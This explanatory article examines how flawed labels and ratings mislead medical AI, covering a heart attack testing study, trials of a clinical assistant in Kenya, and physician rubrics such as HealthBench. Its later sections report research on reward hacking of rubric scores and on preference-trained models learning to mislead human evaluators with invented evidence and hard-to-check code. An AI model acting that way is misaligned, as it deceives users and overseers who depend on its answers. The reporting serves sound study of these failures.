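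An untreated blockage often causes trouble soon afterwards, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted adverse events in the 30 days after each visit. These were death, a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest, and a later diagnosis of heart attack confirmed by a blood test. The rate among eligible untested patients was 1.1%. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk exceeds 2%, so doctors were right not to test most of these patients.

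Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided the scale of predicted risk into ten bands. In the top band, 15.6% of untested patients had an adverse event, and in the next band 6.8% did. The 15.6% is the study's most quoted figure for missed heart attacks, but the top band held only 0.15% of untested patients, or about 90 visits and 14 events in a held-out set of about 60,000 untested visits. Combining the two bands gives a steadier estimate of 8.3%, which is still four times the threshold.

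These patients were at high risk, but a doctor might have known that and decided that they were too frail to treat. To test this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for patients whose doctors hadn't suspected a heart problem. Doctors give anyone they suspect of having a heart problem at least an ECG, and usually a troponin blood test, because both are cheap and guide drug treatment even when the patient can't have a stent. Among high-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test had an adverse event.

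The paper describes both rates as significantly above 2%. But for nearly the same group of patients without an ECG, the appendix reports a rate of 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so 2% is well within the margin of error. The evidence is stronger for patients without a troponin test, whose rate is 6.3% with a standard error of 1.7 points.

A larger uncertainty is that an adverse event may not come from a blockage present during the visit. The count includes deaths from any cause, which are more common among older and sicker people. The 2% threshold allows for some deaths from other causes, but perhaps not enough for the sickest patients. To find out whether a test would have helped them, researchers need to compare similar patients who did and didn't get one.

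### Comparing shifts that test more and less

In a natural experiment, something close to chance determines who gets a treatment, without any researcher arranging it. At this hospital, it was which team of nurses was at the triage desk when a patient arrived. One nurse may notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and mention it to the doctor, while another may blame the weather. Patients are therefore tested more often on some shifts than on others, and they don't choose when to arrive with this in mind.

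Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated a testing rate for each of 3,951 shifts, leaving out the patient under study so that a patient's own test couldn't affect the rate. They then compared the outcomes of similar patients who arrived on different shifts, adjusting for the hour, the day of the week and the season. Age, sex, race, income and heart risk factors were about the same on high-testing and low-testing shifts.

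Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to heart trouble or death over the next year. Someone who looked only at this average would conclude that the extra tests were useless. But among the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts had 2.5 percentage points lower mortality over the year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of 32%. (Another passage of the paper has 2.6 points and 34%.)

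This is the best evidence in the study that doctors were failing to test people who needed it, because it doesn't depend on the model's predicted yield or a clinical threshold. The size of the effect is harder to believe. On the quarter of shifts that tested most, 32.3% of the highest-risk patients were tested, compared with 5.8% on the quarter that tested least. If the mortality figure refers to a gap of about this size, testing about 27 more of every 100 patients would have prevented 2.5 deaths, or roughly one for every 11 tests.

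The study's own cost calculations imply a much smaller benefit. In the highest-risk fifth, 43% of tests led to treatment. The calculations assume that 20% of heart attacks are fatal and that a stent prevents a quarter of the harm. Multiplying these three figures gives about 2%, or one life saved for every 47 tests.

Some of the difference may be real, because a patient whose blockage is found also gets drugs and monitoring, while the 25% comes from trials in which the comparison group already had those. Chance may also explain some of it, since the 95% interval for how the benefit grows with risk runs from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. Or the high-testing shifts may have helped patients in ways unrelated to the test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped lower-risk patients too, and those patients did no better on these shifts. But a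 triage team unusually alert to heart problems might also get patients their drugs sooner, which would mostly help those at high risk. I therefore trust the direction of the effect more than the 2.5 points.

 The experiment also says nothing about patients whom no shift would have tested.

For the same reason, the number of missing tests is uncertain. If only the highest-risk fifth of patients would benefit, and every shift tested them as often as the highest-testing quarter of shifts did, the hospital would add 16% to its current number of tests. If everyone whose predicted risk made a test look cost-effective would benefit, it would add almost 100%.

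Telling doctors to test less wouldn't solve the problem. The lowest-testing shifts tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients than the highest-testing shifts did, but also 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis with data from about four million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people. In this data, 53% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, and they would have added tests equal to at least 18% of the current number. Insurance claims contain no blood results, ECGs or shift times, so this replication supports the finding of wasted tests much better than the finding of missed patients.

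### What a copy of the doctors would have learned

The study also suggests what a model trained on doctors' decisions would have learned. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a series of LASSO models on test results, allowing each a different number of variables, up to 1,500. LASSO predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables and sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero. They then checked how closely each model's scores matched the test results and the doctors' decisions to test in held-out patients.

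The model's scores matched test results best when it used 224 variables, but matched doctors' testing decisions best when it used 49. Among patients with the same score on the 49-variable model, the information added by the larger model predicted who had a blockage but was unrelated to whom the doctors tested.

The likely explanation is that a doctor in a busy emergency department can attend to a few dozen facts but not to hundreds of old laboratory results that each shift the risk slightly. Doctors used the 49 variables fairly well, with clear exceptions. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to have a test. Chest pain raises the risk of a blockage, but not by enough to justify that difference. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure.

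These errors are systematic, so a model trained on the decisions would learn them. But the comparison covers only recorded variables. A doctor who ignores old blood results may be weighing a patient's colour, breathing and manner in ways just as complicated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe this part of their work as exploratory.

### Outcomes that depend on seeking care

Even a test result or a diagnosis enters the records only if the patient goes to a doctor. Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* describes silent heart attacks, in which people feel only a little tired or nothing at all. An attack that no doctor diagnoses never enters the health record, so a model trained on such records learns that the patient was well.

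A recorded heart attack requires a blockage, a patient who seeks help and a doctor who makes the diagnosis. A model trained on the record will predict all three together. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) described a model that predicted strokes among emergency patients. Its strongest predictors included an earlier accidental injury and screening for colon cancer. Neither is likely to cause a stroke, but both are signs of a person who goes to the doctor and whose stroke would therefore be diagnosed. As with the risk score trained on cost, patients with the least access to care look healthier than they are.

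The heart attack study had this problem too. Apart from deaths, it recorded adverse events only when patients came back to the same health system, and another large hospital stood two blocks away. It will have missed some events, so untested patients were probably at higher risk than the figures show. Data on deaths came from Social Security records, which don't depend on where patients sought care, so the mortality result is valuable despite its imprecision. Among tested patients, the study could overcount events, because doctors were more likely to diagnose heart trouble in people already in hospital. For the comparison of shifts, the researchers therefore counted diagnoses only from day 31 onwards.

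One way to avoid this problem is to predict an outcome that is recorded for everyone. Obermeyer describes a later model that predicts sudden cardiac death from an ECG. It was trained on 401,765 ECGs from 119,724 patients, all linked to death records, so knowing the outcome didn't depend on a doctor ordering a test. But whoever fills in a death certificate often has to judge the cause of death, so the label is still partly an expert's description.

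### Outcomes changed by treatment

Treatment can make outcomes misleading even when they are recorded for every patient. In the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues described a model meant to help decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home by predicting who would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals in the data had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they survived more often than other patients.

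In an invented example, 15 in 100 asthma patients might die with ordinary care and 5 in 100 with intensive care, compared with 10 in 100 of other patients. The records contain only the 5 and the 10. A model trained on them correctly predicts that asthma patients die less often under the existing policy. If a hospital uses these predictions to send asthma patients home, they lose the care that kept their death rate low, and the rate may rise to 15 in 100 or more.

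Deleting asthma from the inputs might not fix this, because the model could infer asthma from an inhaler prescription. Caruana and colleagues caught the error because their model was simple enough for a doctor to read and edit. The same pattern could easily go unnoticed in a network with millions of internal numbers.

Treatment has little effect on the target in the heart attack study, because catheterisation shows the blockage before anyone treats it. Treatment has more effect on the counts of adverse events. An untested patient may have gone home with a prescription for blood thinners that prevented a heart attack, and would then count as someone who hadn't needed a test. The model of sudden death has the same problem, because an implanted defibrillator can save a patient who would otherwise have died, and the death records show only that the patient lived.

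### When the records can't decide

Without further assumptions, selective labels leave a wide range of possible rates. Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, 80 of the 200 tested had a blockage, and nobody knows how many of the other 800 did. The overall rate could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. If we assume that doctors test the riskier patients first, the 800 can't have a higher rate than the 200, and the range narrows to between 8% and 40%.

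*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits of this kind for judging whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions when the humans had information that is missing from the data. To get a single answer, it has to assume that, among cases with the same record, the choice of whom to test is unrelated to the outcome. The ECG results show that this assumption was false at the hospital. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives the conditions under which such data can still reveal systematic mistakes by doctors, judges or managers, and a statistical test for those mistakes.

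The problem can get worse once a hospital adopts a model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses what happens when a model's scores determine which outcomes its owner sees, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the people it accepted. Retraining only on those cases can optimise for the wrong objective. If a heart attack model wrongly gave low scores to patients with nausea, and doctors followed it, nobody would test those patients, and there would be no results from them to correct the mistake in the next version.

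Making some decisions at random would prevent this. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argues for partly random decision rules when labels exist only for positive decisions, so that the decision-maker keeps learning about cases it would otherwise reject. A lender that tries this risks some bad loans. A hospital that catheterised 1,000 low-scoring patients at random would spend $28 million, cause about four strokes, and find ten patients with a treatable blockage if one in 100 had one.

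A trial in high-risk patients has the opposite ethical problem, because it would leave half of them untested after the researchers had identified them as likely to have a heart attack. Random testing is easiest to defend for patients near the threshold, where neither the doctors' judgment nor the model's prediction gives a strong reason to test or not to test. But each test makes less difference for these patients, so a trial would need more of them to detect an effect.

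Researchers can also randomise the advice and leave the decision to the doctor. NBER, an American economics research organisation, describes a planned trial of this kind for the heart attack model, under the name HeartSpot. The trial will build the model's predictions into emergency care and measure doctors' decisions and patients' health.

Trials of other tools have had mixed results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports on a trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Some of the doctors received warnings about patients whose ECG suggested a high risk of death, and the trial met its main goal of reducing deaths. *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that another tool was safe and led doctors to follow the evidence more closely, but didn't improve patients' heart outcomes.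 A disappointing result is hard to interpret, because the predictions may have been wrong, the doctors may have ignored them, or the extra care may not have helped.

Even without a trial, the outcomes were hard to obtain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Health Data Platforms*, say that the heart attack study took more than eight years, largely because of restrictions on access to the data. Only hospital employees could use the records, so every analyst had to join the staff. The ECGs were stored as pictures in PDF files, and the team had to write software to turn them back into numbers. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that shared collections of health data would remove much of this difficulty. They also co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that provides access to such data, and hold shares in it.

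## An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics, judged by doctors and by patients' recovery

AI Consult is a language model that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers measured its effect by doctors' ratings of the notes and by patients' recoveries, and got different results. Nobody trained the model on either measure, but the case is relevant to training because developers now use similar expert ratings as training targets.

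### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine and works without a doctor in the room. Whenever the officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. The prompt includes Kenyan treatment guidelines and worked examples. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for serious ones. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes every decision.

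OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom an officer had diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis. A blood test also showed anaemia, which the officer hadn't recorded as a diagnosis. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record.

### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers with and without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two group totals add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

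A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Although they found errors in about half of visits, few of the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later said they weren't feeling better: 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it. That difference could easily be chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

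The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of them scored between 0.22 and 0.29 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but doesn't create a false one. A shared preference for fuller notes could still produce a false difference, because officers with the tool wrote more. By the end of the study, their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group.

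Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of good care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A patient who wants an antibiotic may be satisfied with getting one even if it isn't needed, much as a chatbot's user may approve of a wrong answer. A clinic that counted every patient who sought no further care as a success could end up rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

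### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a second study from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

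Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Each of these differences would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone.

The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool.

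Treatment failure was partly an expert judgement. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two members of the same panel of physicians then decided whether each reported problem counted as a failure and was related to the original complaint. Whether a prescription was inappropriate depends on the reviewer, unlike whether a patient went to hospital. The panel didn't know which officers had used the tool, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group.

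### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the odds ratio of 0.77. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* described the same result using the raw failure rates, which were slightly higher with the tool.

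The likely explanation is that the two groups of officers worked in different places. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, because their patients are sicker or more likely to return, an uneven split can hide a benefit or create the appearance of one. An invented example shows how:

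| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts treatment failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic. It also keeps a few busy officers with many failures from dominating the result.

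The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but each officer worked in only one group, so the adjustment can't fully separate the tool's effect from the skill of the 52 officers who got it. The statistical model can only account for this by widening the interval. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be.

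The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may have had no effect, or it may have prevented a modest number of failures. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is unlikely.

### How many patients a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

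where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the tool does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 11,000 patients per group. But an officer's habits affect the care of all their patients, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this, which would raise the 11,000 to about 16,000.

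The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which needs only about 2,300 patients per group before allowing for clustering and dropout. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes almost five times as many. The trial's estimate, five fewer failures per 1,000, is the same size as that smaller fall. With about 4,700 patients in each group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

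Death or hospitalization was rarer still, occurring in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in these outcomes would require about 60,000 patients per group, even without clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people, a number that fits deaths and hospital stays better than the broader measure of failure. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the work and resources involved.

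Detecting a difference in ratings takes far fewer cases than detecting one in failures, because ratings vary from note to note while 98 of every 100 patients have no failure. Suppose physicians give the top rating to 50% of notes written without the tool and 63% of notes written with it, an odds ratio of about 1.7. By the same formula, about 230 notes per group would be enough to detect this difference before allowing for clustering, and the trial had about 1,000.

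### Better notes or better care

The reviewers may have rated the quality of the notes more than the quality of the care, because they could judge only what an officer had written down. AI Consult flags missing details, and officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so a note could improve without any change in the patient's treatment. During the first study, Penda also told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues, which gave them a reason to write notes that would clear the alerts.

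Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. By their ratings, the tool cut treatment errors by 22% and 19%, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may apply, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Officers who revise their notes to meet one language model's standards will probably also get better ratings from another.

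In the randomised trial, some of the decisions that AI Consult should have improved hardly changed. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Of those newly diagnosed, 17% started treatment with the tool and 24% without it. Among patients with a fever, the panel judged the decision to give or withhold antibiotics correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it. All of these differences could be due to chance, but a tool that substantially improved care should have done better on at least some of these measures.

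The tool may still have improved care in ways the trial couldn't detect. Alastair Denniston, another of its authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change their short-term results. The patient with tonsillitis will probably feel better within 14 days whether or not anyone treats the anaemia. In a case NPR describes, a clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might still have seemed well two weeks later, in which case the trial would have recorded no failure.

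Officers also fully followed the advice in only 20% of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, and partly followed it in another 57%, although the panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers in the two groups shared clinics and could learn from one another, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The high blood pressure figures count against the idea that better notes meant better care across the board, but the infant's diagnosis was a real improvement, evident without rating the notes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could follow patients with long-term conditions such as anaemia or high blood pressure for several months and measure their blood counts or blood pressure. These measurements don't depend on how well the officer writes, and they would change in far more than 2%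 of such patients.

### Physicians' scoring rubrics as tests

Developers usually test medical chatbots with ratings, because they have no patients to follow. HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 invented but realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build it, and it has 48,562 scoring criteria, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists it among the tests the company uses to measure ChatGPT's progress on health questions.

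A rubric is a set of criteria for one conversation. Each criterion has a number of points, which are negative for bad behaviour. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The rubric might give 5 points for advising an examination that day and 3 for asking the baby's age, and take away 4 for suggesting aspirin. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total divided by the 8 positive points available, so a reply that does everything right scores 1. A reply that advises an examination but also suggests aspirin, without asking the baby's age, scores (5 − 4)/8, or about 0.13.

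Rubrics can be incomplete, like radiology reports. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five language models to check the rubrics in HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 conversations. For 89% of the conversations, a majority of the models flagged the rubric as missing something the question called for. The figure is rough because the models often differed on which criteria were flawed.

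The wording of the criteria also affected the scores, because some criteria give full points for "at least one of" several things. When Dixit and Hosseini divided the points among the listed items, scores for the same replies fell by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. The ranking of the six chatbots they compared didn't change, so the wording matters more for judging how good a chatbot is than for choosing the best one. They add that the physicians may have meant exactly what they wrote.

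### Rubrics as training rewards

A developer can also use a rubric's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which extends the method to questions that no program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a version for medicine. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained also grades its own replies against HealthBench criteria.

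Testing such a model on more HealthBench conversations repeats the circular test problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) kept a harder subset for the test. Both designs can show that a model has learned more than the answers to particular questions, but a higher score won't reveal anything physicians tend to leave out of their rubrics.

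In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions, using software-generated rubrics. When a weak model did the scoring, many of the gains were false. Late in training, three stronger models all rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak scorer had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. A typical mistake was to give full credit when a reply met only half of a criterion.

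A better scorer made fewer of these mistakes but didn't solve the problem. The three strong models picked the trained model's replies on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but picked the original model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's replies were almost three times as long as the original's. On a seven-point scale, they scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual accuracy and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

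Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that about 90% of the points rewarded a reply for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A physician can list what a good answer should mention, but not every false statement a bad one might contain. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the balance of points.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, with 76% of the points for including things and 23% for avoiding faults. The same trained model showed a milder version of the pattern on them. Among conversations where both methods produced a winner, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model in 68%, while judges without them preferred the original in 57%. The experiment shows that rubric scores and overall judgements can favour different models, but it can't show which better predicts how a patient would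 fare, because every judge was a language model.

Another option is to reward only what physicians agree on. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains on a subset of HealthBench criteria with strong agreement among physicians, such as when to send someone to emergency care, because these give a more consistent reward. This approach removes the differences between physicians from the reward but keeps any mistakes they share.

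None of these studies checked whether a model with a higher rubric score leaves patients healthier. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites an argument by Alaa and colleagues that medical benchmarks often fail when researchers compare them with real clinical data. The Penda trial is a related test, although its physicians rated officers' notes, not a chatbot's replies. It found a clear gain in ratings but no clear gain in recovery. Developers train on rubrics anyway, partly because rubrics give more feedback sooner. HealthBench supplies about ten graded criteria for every conversation as soon as the model replies, whereas the Penda trial recorded one treatment failure for every 48 patients, after two weeks of follow-up.

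## Language models trained on human approval

AI Consult was not trained to raise the doctors' ratings of clinical notes, but most chatbots go through preference training, which aims to raise people's ratings of their replies. The raters have little time and can't check everything, so a model can earn higher ratings without giving better answers.

### From a correct answer to a predicted rating

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward depends on whether an answer is correct. The human reward is a person's rating of the answer, usually given under time pressure. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward, such as a reward model's score. Developers care about the oracle reward, but they train on the imitation because checking every answer properly costs too much and a training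 run needs far more ratings than people can give.

Each step loses information. Suppose a chatbot summarises a 40-page contract and gets one clause wrong. A rater with three minutes will notice the mistake only if they happen to check the page with that clause. Otherwise they have to judge the summary by how it reads. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed replies that were confident, long or flattering.

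Ratings also depend on how the developer asks for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied how people chose between short stretches of play in a game, where one stretch might earn more points and the other might show better decisions. Training people to judge by one standard or the other changed which stretch they preferred, and in some settings rewording the question did too. They also cite evidence that raters sometimes override their own judgement when they know a system will learn from it.

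The reward model then learns from a limited set of ratings and has to extrapolate to replies unlike any in that set. It also has only the information its developer includes in the input, a limit that mattered a great deal in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could check correctness. The first was to choose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and write an argument for that answer. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct, so the oracle reward was itself an expert description, though a careful one. The second was to write a short program that solved a puzzle. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the puzzle, 34 on average.

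They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which is small compared with commercial chatbots. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest of its puzzle's tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with real evaluators' ratings at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' ratings correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with their ratings at only 0.49.

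Real people then judged the models before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
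|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there isn't due to a different mix of questions. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

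Before training, the reading model often supported wrong answers with nonsensical evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and defended the same answer throughout. After training, the programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the puzzle's own tests. Before training, the model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3%, and its code was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

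Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for giving the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. On 160 of the same questions, these models were right more often, while approval rose slightly or fell. When they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. On the reading task, their arguments were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded good arguments, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". The comparison suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

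Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained on approval.

### A story that the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that much of the reading result may come from how Wen and colleagues set up the training. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

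So in most cases, neither the model writing the arguments nor the model scoring them had enough information to identify the right answer. Training could raise the score only by making the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the run that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model that could fit the whole story, gave the reward model the story too, and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the full story. But even without the full story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the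 older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length ones. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

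The reward model is only partly comparable to a hurried person. An evaluator with three minutes can't read a whole 3,700-word passage, which takes about 15 minutes, but they can search it for a quotation and find that it isn't there. The reward model couldn't search the passage. The reading result is therefore good evidence of what happens when a rater has no way to tell right from wrong, but poor evidence of how much ordinary preference training misleads people.

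The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the puzzles, and a limit on program length may have favoured dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect. A separate weakness is that the run's training reward came from two easy tests, not from people. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three runs and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Nobody in this exchange tested a large model or gave evaluators as much time as they wanted.

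### Copying a blind spot and exploiting one

A model trained to copy chest X-ray reports leaves out what radiologists leave out. Training on human approval can exploit a rater's weakness much more than copying does, because it samples many replies from the model and reinforces the kinds that score highest.

Suppose raters have no time to check quotations, and a model answers hard questions in the three ways shown below. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of reply by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

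| Kind of reply | Approved by raters | Share at the start | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 30% | 58% | 20% |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong, with an invented quotation | 90% | 10% | 32% | 80% |
| Overall approval | | 42% | 72% | 86% |

At first, training mostly removes obvious mistakes, and the share of correct replies nearly doubles. Replies with invented quotations then replace correct ones, because raters approve them more often. Accuracy ends up lower than it started, even though approval rises throughout. A model trained to copy the original replies would have kept invented quotations at 10%.

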